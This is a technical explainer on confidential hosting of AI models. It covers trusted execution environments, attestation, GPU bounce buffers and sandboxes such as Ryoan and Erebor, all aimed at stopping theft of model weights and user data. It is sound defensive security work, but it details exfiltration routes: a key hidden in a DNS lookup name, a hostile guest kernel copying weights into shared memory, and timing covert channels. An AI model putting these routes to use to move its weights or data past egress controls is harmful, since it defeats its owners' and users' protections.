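# Controlling what a confidentially hosted AI model can export through shared input and output channels

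## What confidential hosting protects and what it leaves open

Confidential hosting means running an AI model on someone else's computers without letting their owner read what the model is working on. It relies on confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a processor needs unencrypted values to calculate with, and whoever administers a machine can ordinarily read its memory. Confidential computing therefore uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the hardware seals off from the operating system and the operator. A TEE keeps people outside it from reading the data, but it does not by itself stop the software inside from sending data out, and a hosted model has to send out its answers to be useful.

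Inference is running a trained model on an input to get an output. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three English words come to about four tokens. The model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode what it can do. A 2024 report on protecting weights by the research organisation RAND put those of the most advanced models at terabytes of storage and explained why a thief would want them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and computing power for inference, which RAND estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can then use the model without anyone monitoring or restricting it.

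### Three parties that do not trust each other

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the usual description of the three parties involved. The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture (the order and layout of the calculations) secret from the other two. The data owner, usually the end user, wants to keep the inputs and outputs secret in the same way. The service provider hosts the service on machines it owns, in a cloud or on a customer's premises, and has a commercial interest in assuring the other two that it cannot see their secrets. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, a company that runs a licensed model in its own data centre is both data owner and service provider, and the model owner then wants protection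 from its own customer.

A system can protect the model's weights without protecting the user's data, or the reverse. If the provider decrypts each prompt on arrival and then passes it on, the weights may still be safe from the provider, but the prompts are not. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a short account of the company's early work on such a system, identifies two servers that need the user's text unencrypted, one that receives the request and turns it into tokens and one that runs the model. Only the server that runs the model needs the weights.

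### How a TEE obtains the key to the weights

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers, defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as one where unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data inside, or change the code that is running. Current processors do this largely by encrypting memory with keys that software cannot access. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, so existing programs can run in it without changes. The host is everything around the TEE, including the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the drivers, the network and the staff. The host still carries all the traffic, so part of the memory has to stay readable to it.

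Isolation is of little use to a remote model owner who cannot tell a real TEE from a program that imitates one. Attestation addresses this with a signed hardware report of which code a TEE is running. Another party checks the report before releasing anything valuable. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, with the freshness check that the Confidential Computing Consortium describes, the sequence for a rented data centre is roughly as follows.

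1. The model owner encrypts the weights and places them in the provider's storage. The key stays on a key server, a service that releases decryption keys only to a TEE whose attestation it accepts.
2. The host starts a TEE containing a small loader program. The hardware computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The loader contains no secrets, since its image sits unencrypted on the host and anyone there could extract them.
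3. The loader copies in the encrypted weights, generates a fresh pair of keys (one public, one private) and contacts the key server through the host. The key server replies with a random challenge.
4. The hardware produces a report containing the code's hash, the challenge and the loader's new public key, and signs it.
5. The key server checks the signature back to the manufacturer, compares the hash with that of the approved loader, and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent, so that the host cannot replay an old report.
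6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights key with the loader's public key and sends it back. The host carries the message but cannot open it, because the private key exists only inside the TEE. The loader decrypts the weights and starts serving requests.

A user's software can run the same check and encrypt a prompt so that only the attested TEE can read it.

The arrangement's security depends on the key server's independence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the key server is the cloud provider's own key-management product, the provider could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights, and an intruder in the model owner's administrator account could decrypt them with one policy edit.

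The key server can use a matching hash to confirm which program is running, but not whether that program would send the weights to an outsider. Someone has to read the source code to check that. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require that the program do nothing with weights or inputs beyond what inference needs. They want all three parties to be able to audit the source and confirm that the compiled program matches it, for instance through a build process that yields an identical file for everyone who repeats it. Even a perfect audit of the loader would not establish what a model will write, because one approved loader can run many different models.

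### What the threat model assumes

Confidential computing assumes that everything outside the TEE may be hostile. The *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public review draft from the American non-profit MITRE, gives the attacker full control of the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and the disks. The attacker can also stop and start virtual machines and tamper with the queues that carry data in and out, but cannot probe the processor die or break standard encryption. When three parties are involved, each treats the other two as attackers.

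TEEs do not guarantee availability. A host can always cut the power, deprive a virtual machine of resources or drop its packets. This is useful for controlling outgoing data, because a host that cannot read a message can still delay or block it.

The sources disagree about physical attacks. The consortium counts simple ones as in scope, such as pulling out memory chips or plugging a hostile device into a port. But the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that the hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their own security targets. ANSSI concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and advises anyone worried about this to find a provider they trust or use their own hardware. It still recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer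 of protection. Anthropic said in June 2025 that its own design would rely for the time being on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI accelerators were not yet well established. Deployed systems therefore fall short, by varying amounts, of the design goal of treating everything outside as potentially hostile.

RAND defines five security levels by the strength of the attacker a system should withstand. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professional but opportunistic attackers, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND lists confidential computing among the measures for SL4, provided an audit has established that the code in the TEE does not leak the weights. In 2024, RAND judged that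 nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### Four things that might leave

"Exfiltration" covers several different losses, and a rule that stops one may do nothing about another.

| What leaves | How large it is | Who wants it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Terabytes for a leading model | The model owner, and the public where the model is dangerous |
| A user's data | From a few words to whole archives | The data owner, and the provider that promised not to see it |
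| Small secrets, such as keys and credentials | 32 bytes for a 256-bit encryption key | Whoever relies on the secret: the model owner for the weights key, the user for a session key |
| Harmful or unauthorised content | Sometimes a few sentences | The model owner and those whom the content could hurt, though perhaps not the user who asked for it |

Stealing the weights means moving terabytes, which takes time and shows up in traffic volumes, so an egress cap (a limit on how many bytes may leave in a given time) can protect them. A 32-byte key is some thirty billion times smaller than a terabyte and would fit in a single ordinary reply. The threat model assumes the attacker can already read the provider's storage, including the encrypted weights, so an attacker who obtains the weights key does not need to smuggle the weights out. The architecture is also a smaller secret than the weights,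 and RAND notes that an engineer can carry it out in their head.

Harmful content differs from the other three because the recipient may be the person entitled to the output, so encryption does not stop its delivery. Anthropic has suggested one possible safeguard, a loader that will not run inference without a signature from a safety classifier, a second program that judges whether a request is acceptable. But the model owner's wish to check outputs conflicts with the user's wish for privacy. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) write that users of encrypted messaging are entitled to expect that outsiders can learn nothing about a message, not even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. When such messages go to an AI model away from the user's device, they ask that no third party be able to see or use the content,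 or anything derived from it, and that the system use it only to fulfil that user's requests. Under that standard, even a filter that only reports to the model owner that an answer broke a rule discloses information about the content.

### The confinement problem

MITRE's draft treats theft by a compromised program inside the TEE as a separate threat. To counter it, the draft relies on software in the virtual machine that blocks connections to any address not on an approved list, rather than on memory encryption. MITRE adds that this cannot stop data from leaving by permitted routes unless something inspects the traffic in depth.

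The distinction between keeping observers out and keeping data in long predates TEEs. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to a service program written by someone else. Even if the computer prevents the program from accessing anything the customer has not granted it, the program can still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Bad work produces wrong results that the customer may notice, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is how to prevent such a program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. Lampson sorted the channels through which it might leak information into three kinds.

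Storage channels are places that the program can write to and an outsider can read, immediately or later. The obvious example is a file in the owner's directory, but file locks can also serve as a channel. Suppose a system doesn't let one program open a file for writing while another has it open for reading. A program with only read permission can then signal a bit by opening or closing the file, and a second program can read the bit by trying to open the file for writing and seeing whether it gets an error. Lampson showed that three such files are enough to send any stream of bits, with one file carrying the bit and the other two signaling "sent" and "received".

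Legitimate channels are the ones the program must have to do its work. Lampson's example was the bill, since the program's owner has to receive a copy and the program can encode data in the amounts. A strict format can squeeze this to a few bits or tens of bits, but getting to zero takes much more. Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. A program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while another program on the same machine notices the slowdowns. Noise does not rescue the defender, because suitable coding gets the message through so long as the effect is not exactly zero, though perhaps very slowly. (A side channel is a related but different hazard: there the observer infers a secret, say from power consumption, without the program's cooperation.)

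For a hosted model the answer takes the place of the bill, and it has far more room in it.

Lampson's remedies are hard to apply to a TEE. His simplest rule forbids the confined program to call any other program, but a TEE reaches every disk and network through the host. A looser rule permits calls to programs that are themselves confined or trusted, and Lampson relied on a trusted operating system to enforce it. Confidential hosting treats the machine's own operating system and hypervisor as hostile, and the host may be the intended recipient of the leak. Even an honest host can only count, delay or refuse encrypted messages it cannot read. A TEE also makes leaks harder to observe by disabling the breakpoints and traces an operator would normally use to watch a suspicious program.

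Lampson's masking rule requires the caller to determine everything a program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. A customer can calculate the correct bill from a price list, but nobody can determine what a model should answer without running it again somewhere trustworthy. Where full enforcement is impractical, Lampson proposed accepting some leakage and limiting the capacity of the covert channels. But a designer has to know that a channel exists before blocking or limiting it. Lampson held that the number of channels in a system is surprisingly large but finite, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity.

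## Listing every path by which data enters and leaves

A confidential virtual machine has private memory, which only it can read, and shared memory, which the host and devices such as disks and network cards can also read. Everything the machine deliberately sends or receives goes through shared memory, except for a few values it passes to the hypervisor when requesting a service. An inventory of paths therefore starts with shared memory. It also has to record each message's destination, because some of the traffic in shared memory never leaves the protected system.

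### How a page becomes private or shared

Processors manage memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. The guest operating system, which runs inside the virtual machine, decides which pages to share.

With AMD SEV-SNP, the guest marks a page as private by setting one bit in its page table, which translates a program's addresses into physical ones. The processor checks a second table that records which virtual machine owns each physical page, and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that a guest owns. With Intel TDX, the top bit of the address the guest uses for a page indicates whether the page is private or shared, and each kind has its own translation table. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, by Yang, Sonji and Jog, explains that Intel's signed TDX Module manages the table for private pages and the hypervisor manages the one for shared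 pages.

To share a page, the guest changes the mark and asks the hypervisor to update its own records. The memory controller then stops applying the virtual machine's encryption key to that page. This happens throughout normal operation, not just at start-up. Yang and colleagues traced a program launching a calculation on an accelerator chip and found that the driver allocated a new buffer and converted private pages to shared ones during the launch. A designer who uses that driver therefore can't simply freeze the set of shared pages after boot.

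Devices normally use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without involving the processor's cores. Confidential virtual machines treat devices as untrusted, so the hardware blocks device access to private pages. A device also lacks the encryption key, so it could not decrypt the raw contents of a private page.

### How a network packet gets out

Since the network card cannot fetch a packet from private memory, the guest has to copy the packet to a place the card can reach. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describe the usual practice, which for a network reply works like this:

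1. The serving program writes the reply in private memory and encrypts it there, typically with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.
2. The guest splits the result into packets and adds the addresses, which stay readable.
3. The guest copies each packet into a bounce buffer in shared memory and adds an entry to a queue that the host watches.
4. The host, or the network card using DMA, picks up the packet and sends it.

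Incoming packets take the same route in reverse. Disk traffic works the same way, except that disk-encryption software does the job of TLS.

The network bounce buffer does not encrypt anything, so the host can read whatever a program sends without TLS, even though the program runs inside a TEE. The inventory should therefore record, for each path, which software encrypts the data and who holds the key at the other end.

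### SGX and Nitro Enclaves

Intel SGX, an older technology, has a TEE called an enclave, which protects a region inside one program rather than a whole virtual machine. The operating system stays outside the enclave, so enclave code cannot open a file or send a packet directly. Instead, it copies the arguments into the program's ordinary memory and leaves protected mode so that the untrusted part of the program can carry out the operation. Developers declare these calls in an interface file, which gives an auditor a list of the intended exits. The hardware does not enforce this list, so enclave code can also write data anywhere in the program's ordinary memory, where the host can read it.

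A Nitro Enclave on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, is a small virtual machine with no network card or disk of its own. Its only data connection is a local socket to the virtual machine that launched it. A proxy at the other end of the socket can relay traffic to a list of approved services. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the same arrangement in their reference design, where a single predefined tunnel links the enclave to the host. They warn that the proxy's list can be too permissive or fall out of date when the enclave's software changes.

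A single socket shortens the inventory, but weights, keys, prompts and answers all pass through it, and each needs its own entry. The proxy runs outside the TEE, so it can contain a misbehaving enclave only if the operator is honest.

### How NVIDIA extends the protection to a GPU

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory and connect to the main processor through a link called PCIe. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU with confidential computing in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Much of the design is proprietary, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from patents, presentations and experiments with the open-source part of the driver, and they mark where they had to guess.

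When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it reserves most of its memory, for example 90%, as a compute protected region. A firewall stops the host from reading this region over PCIe. The data inside is not encrypted, because NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe the memory. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks that engine from accessing memory outside the region, and any attempt causes a fault.

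The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and a controller on the GPU negotiate a master secret and derive 44 session keys from it. There are separate keys for different hardware engines, for most directions of data transfer, and for the operating system and user programs. The virtual machine also checks a signed attestation report from the GPU before giving it any work.

**Copying data.** To send data to the GPU, the driver encrypts it in private memory and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results come back the same way under a different key. The copy engine encrypts whatever it moves from the protected region to unprotected memory. Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the host cannot replay an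 old message.

**Sending commands.** The processor sends instructions to the GPU by writing them into command buffers. These can contain memory addresses and details of the operations, so they need protection too. The first commands go to a security processor on the GPU. The driver signs them but doesn't encrypt them, since they contain no secrets. They set up 16 launch channels inside the protected region, and later commands travel through those channels encrypted. Gu and colleagues observed this for the driver's memory management and inferred a similar process for users' GPU programs, which rely on a closed driver. NVIDIA's presentation *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* shows encrypted command buffers in the small part of GPU memory outside the protected region.

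Other ways of protecting the accelerator would change the inventory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator holds the decryption key and the main processor passes along ciphertext. A filter on the main processor could not read the answers, so it would have to run on the accelerator. They also describe a design in which the hardware reserves an ordinary accelerator for the TEE but does not encrypt the link between them, and they caution that this is not completely secure.

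### What the encrypted transfers cost

Yang and colleagues measured the overhead on a server with two Intel Xeon Gold 6530 processors and 94 GB H100 NVL GPUs. They compared the same programs running in a TDX virtual machine and in an ordinary one. They had to run the GPU in a developer mode, rather than the full confidential mode, to read its performance counters.

Transfers between the CPU and the GPU peaked at 3.03 GB per second in confidential mode. The main bottleneck was encryption on the CPU, where a single core reached 3.36 GB per second with the same cipher.

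| Operation | Average effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Copying data | 5.8 times as long (19.7 times in the worst program) |
| Allocating GPU memory | 5.7 times as long |
| Launching a calculation on the GPU | 1.4 times as long |
| The calculation itself, with data already on the GPU | 0.5% longer |

Confidential mode barely slows calculations because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. Programs that move pages between the processor and GPU on demand are the exception. In confidential mode, their calculations took 189 times as long on average as the ordinary baseline, compared with about 5 times as long without it.

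A language model mostly avoids this problem because it loads its weights once and then exchanges small amounts of data. Yang and colleagues served Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using vLLM. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 12% with one request at a time and a sequence length of 128 tokens, but made no measurable difference with 128 simultaneous requests and 1,024 tokens. Confidential mode had slightly higher throughput in a few configurations, so small differences in these results are weak evidence.

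### Several GPUs, and the Blackwell generation

A model with terabytes of weights does not fit on one GPU, and the links between GPUs have had weaker protection than the link to the processor. As of NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the standard confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine on both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, and both still used bounce buffers (NVIDIA, 2025). The company described the one-GPU limit as temporary.

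Hopper also has a Protected PCIe mode, which assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single confidential virtual machine. Traffic between the processor and the GPUs is encrypted, but traffic between the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect, is plaintext. Anyone able to tap those connections could see the model's intermediate results, so the inventory should list NVLink as a path that only physical security protects. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to add NVLink encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) lists a multi-GPU mode for Blackwell, but the release notes from the same month list only single-GPU modes as supported on that generation, so a deployment's protection depends on its software version as well as its chips.

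Eight 80 GB GPUs provide only 640 GB of memory, so the largest models need several servers. Network cards can often read GPU memory directly through GPUDirect RDMA, but the release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. Data moving between GPUs in different servers therefore has to pass through the confidential virtual machine and its network path, where software must encrypt it.

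Trusted I/O, a newer approach, removes the bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that once the virtual machine has established trust in a device, the two can exchange data directly while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. The processor and the GPU both have to support this, and any PCIe switch between them has to pass the encrypted traffic through. Gu and colleagues see a security benefit as well as a time saving, because developers no longer choose which objects to encrypt in software and so are less likely to miss one. But the virtual machine has to trust a device that can access its private memory.

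### One chat request, hop by hop

Suppose a user sends a question, encrypted for the attested TEE, to a model running on one H100 in a confidential virtual machine.

| Hop | Location | Form of the data | What the host can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The internet and the provider's network | Ciphertext that only the user and the TEE can open | Sender's address, size, time |
| 2 | Network bounce buffer in shared memory | The same ciphertext | The same details |
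| 3 | Private memory, where software decrypts the question and converts it into tokens | Plaintext | Processor activity, but not the contents |
| 4 | GPU bounce buffer in shared memory | Ciphertext under a GPU session key | Size, time and some queue headers |
| 5 | Protected region of the GPU, where the model calculates the answer | Plaintext | That the GPU is busy |
| 6 | GPU bounce buffer, in the other direction | Ciphertext under a different session key | Size and time |
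| 7 | Private memory, where software turns tokens into text and encrypts it for the user | Plaintext until the encryption step | Processor activity, but not the contents |
| 8 | Network bounce buffer and the provider's network | Ciphertext that only the user and the TEE can open | Recipient's address, size, time |

If the service streams its answer, hops 5 to 8 repeat as new text appears, so the host can observe a series of sizes and times.

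If the provider instead decrypts the question on arrival, at a server outside the TEE, the question stays readable from that server to hop 3. Pattern Labs and Anthropic see no point in re-encrypting it on its way into the TEE, since the provider has already had access. A service that prepares tokens on one server and runs the model on another, as in Anthropic's early design, has an additional network hop between the two.

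### Why a rule on outputs belongs on the tunnel

Hop 6 carries data from the GPU to another part of the protected system. The data passes through memory that the host can read, but only those two parts have the keys to decrypt it, so this hop is not an export. The answer reaches someone outside through the network tunnel at hop 8, so a rule on outputs should apply there.

Llama-3-8B illustrates the problem with capping data through the GPU buffer. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 16 GB, all of which must pass through the buffer before the model can answer anything. Loading them takes a little over five seconds at the measured peak rate. A 500-token answer, by contrast, is only about 2 KB. Any cap on the buffer must be high enough to let the weights load, which makes it far too loose to protect them. A limit on the tunnel can be much closer to the size of normal answers.

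Filtering at hop 6 is also awkward, because the data there is token numbers and numerical results rather than finished text. A filter that needs to read the answer should run at hop 7, before the answer is encrypted for the user. A rule that only counts bytes can also run at hop 8, because it does not need a key to decrypt the answer.

All of this assumes that the software inside the TEE uses the GPU buffer as intended. The buffer is still shared memory, so a malicious program could write unencrypted weights into it, where the host could read them, and a rule on the tunnel would not catch that.

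### Paths that are easy to forget

Running a hosted model takes several connections besides the one between the user and the model, which is usually the only one a diagram shows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss most of the ones listed below.

| Path | What crosses it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted weights coming in; caches and saved files going out | Which outputs are written to disk, and who has the disk key |
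| Key server | Attestation reports going out; keys coming in | Whether the TEE verifies the server's identity |
| GPU attestation services | Requests for certificate status and reference values | Whether these are the only requests allowed to those addresses |
| Name lookups | Names of the servers the TEE wants to reach | Whether the TEE can look up any name it likes |
| Search and outside tools | Queries going out; documents coming in | Whether queries contain parts of the user's prompt |
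| Logs and monitoring | Error messages and usage figures | Whether messages quote prompts or answers |
| Crash dumps | Copies of the failed program's memory | Whether dumps are disabled or stay encrypted |
| Management agents | Commands from the operator and status reports | Whether the TEE needs such an agent at all |
| Performance counters and debug mode | Details of the program's execution, or its memory | Whether attestation rejects machines that have them enabled |

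Name lookups can carry data out, though they appear harmless. Before connecting to a server by name, a program sends the name to a name server, often unencrypted, to get the numerical address. A program that can choose the name can hide a message in it. A 32-byte key takes up 52 characters when written in letters and digits, and one part of a domain name can hold 63. A single lookup could therefore carry the key to whoever runs the name server for that domain, even if the program never connects to the address it gets back. A service that connects to only a few fixed servers can store their addresses in advance and avoid lookups.

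The key server is harder to remove. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping it offline for particularly risky models and connecting it only when a TEE needs to decrypt the weights. They also describe running the key service inside the TEE, which eliminates the external connection. They read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this design, but it is difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no persistent storage for a key.

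During GPU attestation, software in the virtual machine uses one outside NVIDIA service to check whether the GPU's certificates are still valid and another to download reference values for the firmware and driver. If a strict list of approved addresses omits these services, the GPU may be unable to start work, and an administrator in a hurry may then open more of the network than necessary.

Crash dumps and logs can expose data that is encrypted elsewhere in the system. When a program crashes, the operating system may save a copy of its memory to help developers find the fault. For an inference program, that copy can include prompts, keys and parts of the weights. It may then be sent to the operator like any other diagnostic file.

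Performance counters record activity such as how often a program accesses memory, which can reveal information about secret data. NVIDIA turns them off in full confidential mode, so Yang and colleagues needed developer mode. NVIDIA says a GPU in developer mode will fail attestation, but its "ready" setting is already on. In full confidential mode, the GPU won't run work until someone turns that setting on. A service that skips attestation could therefore run in developer mode without anyone noticing. CPU enclaves have a similar problem with debug mode, which lets an outsider inspect the running program. The key server should not release keys to any machine whose attestation shows that debugging is on.

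### Why inputs need the same attention

A program's intended output paths matter less once an attacker controls the program. An attacker can gain that control through incoming data if the program has a bug in how it reads its input. For example, a program might set aside space for a message based on the message's stated length, then copy in more than fits. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker can craft the message so that this makes the program run the attacker's instructions.

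Encryption does not prevent such an attack, since the attacker may be an ordinary user with a valid connection. Attestation will not reveal it either, because the hash describes the approved program as it was loaded. The TEE can still pass the check after an attacker has taken over. The attacker's code can then read whatever the program could, including decrypted weights and possibly other users' prompts, and send data over connections that are already open.

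Prompts are only one input. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker controlling the host can pose as a server and send malformed replies to the software in the TEE that handles keys, TLS or name lookups. The model's weights and architecture are also inputs. A general-purpose loader has to parse them, and they come from a party that the user and the provider may not trust. The TEE also runs the Linux kernel and libraries such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of them can expose the whole TEE.

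The host can change a message in shared memory while the guest is reading it. If the guest checks a length field there and then reads it again, the second value may be different. The guest can avoid this by copying the message into private memory first and checking the copy. In the GPU command channel that Gu and colleagues examined, the driver copies replies from the GPU into private memory before verifying and decrypting them. The host can interfere with the queue that points to the first set-up commands, but the GPU rejects any command with an invalid signature. The host can therefore disrupt the service but cannot make the GPU run the host's commands.

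Network input has no equivalent protection, because the service has to accept messages from strangers. The main defence is to run less software that could have flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty system image, adding only the libraries the program needs, and closing unused ports. They also warn that fixing a bug is not enough if the key server still accepts the old version. An attacker who controls the host can start the old program, let it obtain the weights key with a valid attestation, and then exploit the bug. Retiring a flawed version therefore requires removing its hash from the key server's list. An attacker who uses the bug to take over the virtual machine can also switch off any output filter running in it.

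## Keeping the software inside from opening other channels

A rule on the network tunnel works only if data has no other way out, and the software in a confidential virtual machine can open one. The guest kernel, the core of the operating system inside the virtual machine, decides which memory pages the host can read. An attacker who controls that kernel can copy decrypted weights into shared memory, where the host can collect them without using the tunnel. Copying a terabyte would take about five and a half minutes at 3.03 GB per second, the peak rate Yang and colleagues measured for encrypted transfers to a GPU. A plain copy within memory should be faster because it skips the encryption that slowed those transfers.

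### Why the hardware allows it

AMD and Intel deliberately let the guest share memory with the host, since it could not use an ordinary disk or network card otherwise. On AMD's processors, the host can read a shared page even if it is encrypted, because any key it uses belongs to the hypervisor, as the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* explains. In an example from Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, the guest marks a 2 MB region as private and later asks to share a single 4 KB page within it. A leak could therefore use one small page surrounded by memory that the host cannot read.

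On Intel's processors, the guest has to ask the TDX Module to convert a page, using an instruction called tdcall. Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues (2025) note in *Erebor* that a hostile kernel could use tdcall to convert a program's memory and let a device fetch the contents. An ordinary program cannot, because the processor reserves the instruction for the kernel. A compromised inference program would have to take over the kernel, for example through a bug, or find another way to get data out.

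A hostile kernel may not need to convert private memory to shared memory, because it could copy data into the bounce buffers, which are already shared. Attestation would not reveal this copying, because it covers the software only as it was loaded.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three routes by which a user's data can escape from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. Weights and keys can escape by the same routes.

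| Route | Example | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel takes the data | It shares the program's pages, or reads the processor's registers when an interrupt pauses the program | Keeping the program's memory and registers out of the kernel's reach |
| The program hands the data over | It writes a file or sends a packet | Refusing such requests once the program has the data |
| The program signals the data covertly | It encodes bits in the details or frequency of its requests to the kernel | Refusing the requests altogether, and fixing the size and timing of the output |

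### A monitor above the guest kernel

One remedy is to run a small trusted program, usually called a monitor, at a higher privilege level than the kernel. AMD's SEV-SNP provides four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs) inside a confidential virtual machine, and software at the highest level can restrict which pages the lower levels may access. If the monitor blocks the kernel from reading a page, the kernel cannot copy it into shared memory. Intel's counterpart, TD partitioning, lets a trusted layer inside a TDX virtual machine run the ordinary operating system as a nested guest.

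*Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) describes a deployment of this kind for serving a language model. A monitor at AMD's highest privilege level creates enclaves inside the confidential virtual machine to protect users' private keys from bugs in other software.

Such enclaves block only the first route in the table. Zhang and colleagues found that two systems built on AMD's levels, Veil and NestedSGX, trust the program inside the enclave. The kernel cannot read the program's memory, but the program can still make system calls (requests to the kernel for services such as opening a file) and hypercalls (the equivalent requests to the hypervisor). A malicious program can use either to send data out.

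*Confining Untrusted Programs within Confidential VMs* (2024) uses the same privilege levels to restrict the program as well. Its prototype, Cabin, isolates untrusted programs and filters their system calls. Switching between levels is slow, so a system call routed through Cabin took several times as long as a normal one. Cabin added about 5% to the total running time of Nbench, a general processor benchmark, and about 10% to that of WolfSSL, an encryption library. These results are a weak guide to the slowdown for a language model, which would depend on how often the serving software calls the kernel.

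Getting the cloud provider to cooperate is a harder problem than speed. Zhang and colleagues note that Veil and NestedSGX need changes to the host's hypervisor, which a tenant cannot make. Some providers already run their own software, called a paravisor, at the highest level for tasks such as moving a running virtual machine to another server. A tenant's monitor then has to fit beneath the paravisor, and the tenant has to trust or audit it. Zhang and colleagues are willing to trust it because outsiders build paravisors as open source and could formally verify them. A model owner who regards the provider as an attacker would want to confirm that the paravisor in use is one of these open-source ones, and attestation can help with that.

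### Ryoan

In *Ryoan*, Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) assume that the program processing a user's data may be colluding with the machine's operator to steal the data. They run this untrusted program, which they call a module, in a sandbox that confines it, and they run the sandbox in an SGX enclave that keeps the operator out.

The sandbox builds on Native Client, a Google tool for running untrusted machine code. Before the module starts, a checker disassembles it and confirms that it cannot access memory outside its own region. SGX alone does not prevent such access. The checker also rejects modules that contain SGX instructions or generate new code while running.

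A module then goes through a fixed cycle:

1. It starts up with no user data and can read files or use the network to load what it needs, such as a database.
2. It announces that it is ready. The sandbox reads the user's entire input before passing any of it on.
3. From then on, the module cannot make system calls to the host. The sandbox supplies replacements inside the enclave, including temporary files held in memory.
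4. The module writes its result. The sandbox pads or cuts the result to a length calculated in advance from the length of the input, encrypts it and sends it.
5. The sandbox restores the module to its state before it saw the input.

The fixed length stops a module from encoding a secret in the size of its answer. The reset prevents it from collecting secrets from one request and leaking them during another. Restarting the module each time would be slow, so the sandbox restores only the changed memory pages from a saved copy. In tests, a virus scanner took about 24 seconds to load its database and about an eighth of a second to scan an email, while a reset took less than 10 milliseconds.

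Requests can pass through modules from several companies. Each piece of data carries tags naming the parties whose secrets it may contain, and a module that has read someone else's data loses access to the outside. A company can remove only its own tag. In one example, a module from the genetics company 23andMe sends health data to Amazon's machine learning module. The result goes to a second 23andMe module, which checks that it does not reveal 23andMe's methods before removing 23andMe's tag. The sandbox removes the user's tag only when it sends the result to the user over an encrypted connection.

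One remaining channel is the time the module takes. If it can finish at any of *N* predetermined times, it can signal at most log₂ *N* bits per request, so eight possible times allow three bits. If a user submits the same data repeatedly, a module with access to random numbers can pick a different part of the input on each run and eventually leak all of it. Without random numbers, it would behave the same way and leak the same bits each time. Hunt and colleagues say that a fixed processing time would close the channel, but their prototype does not include one. They also treat as out of scope leaks through the processor's caches, memory access patterns and performance counters, which colluding software can use to signal quickly.

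The researchers compared four services with the same programs running on ordinary Linux. Image recognition took 27% longer and a health prediction service took 419% longer, with email filtering and translation in between. The health service slowed down most because each prediction needed only about a millisecond of calculation, so buffering, padding and resets took up most of the time. These figures are partly estimates, because the researchers had a laptop with the first version of SGX and simulated the overhead of features that the design needed from the second.

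A chat service built this way could not stream an answer word by word, because the sandbox waits for the whole result. It would also have to pad short answers to the maximum allowed length. The user would have to resend the conversation with each new message, since the module keeps nothing between messages.

Ryoan also does little to stop a model's weights from leaving in an answer. Hunt and colleagues trust each company's module with that company's own secrets and rely on other tools to deal with bugs that leak them. The design is therefore much better suited to protecting users from a model provider than the provider from users.

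### Erebor

Erebor, by Zhang and colleagues, brings this kind of sandbox to confidential virtual machines. It splits the guest kernel's privilege in two, giving full control to its monitor and less control to the rest of the kernel. This design doesn't need AMD's privilege levels or any change to the hypervisor.

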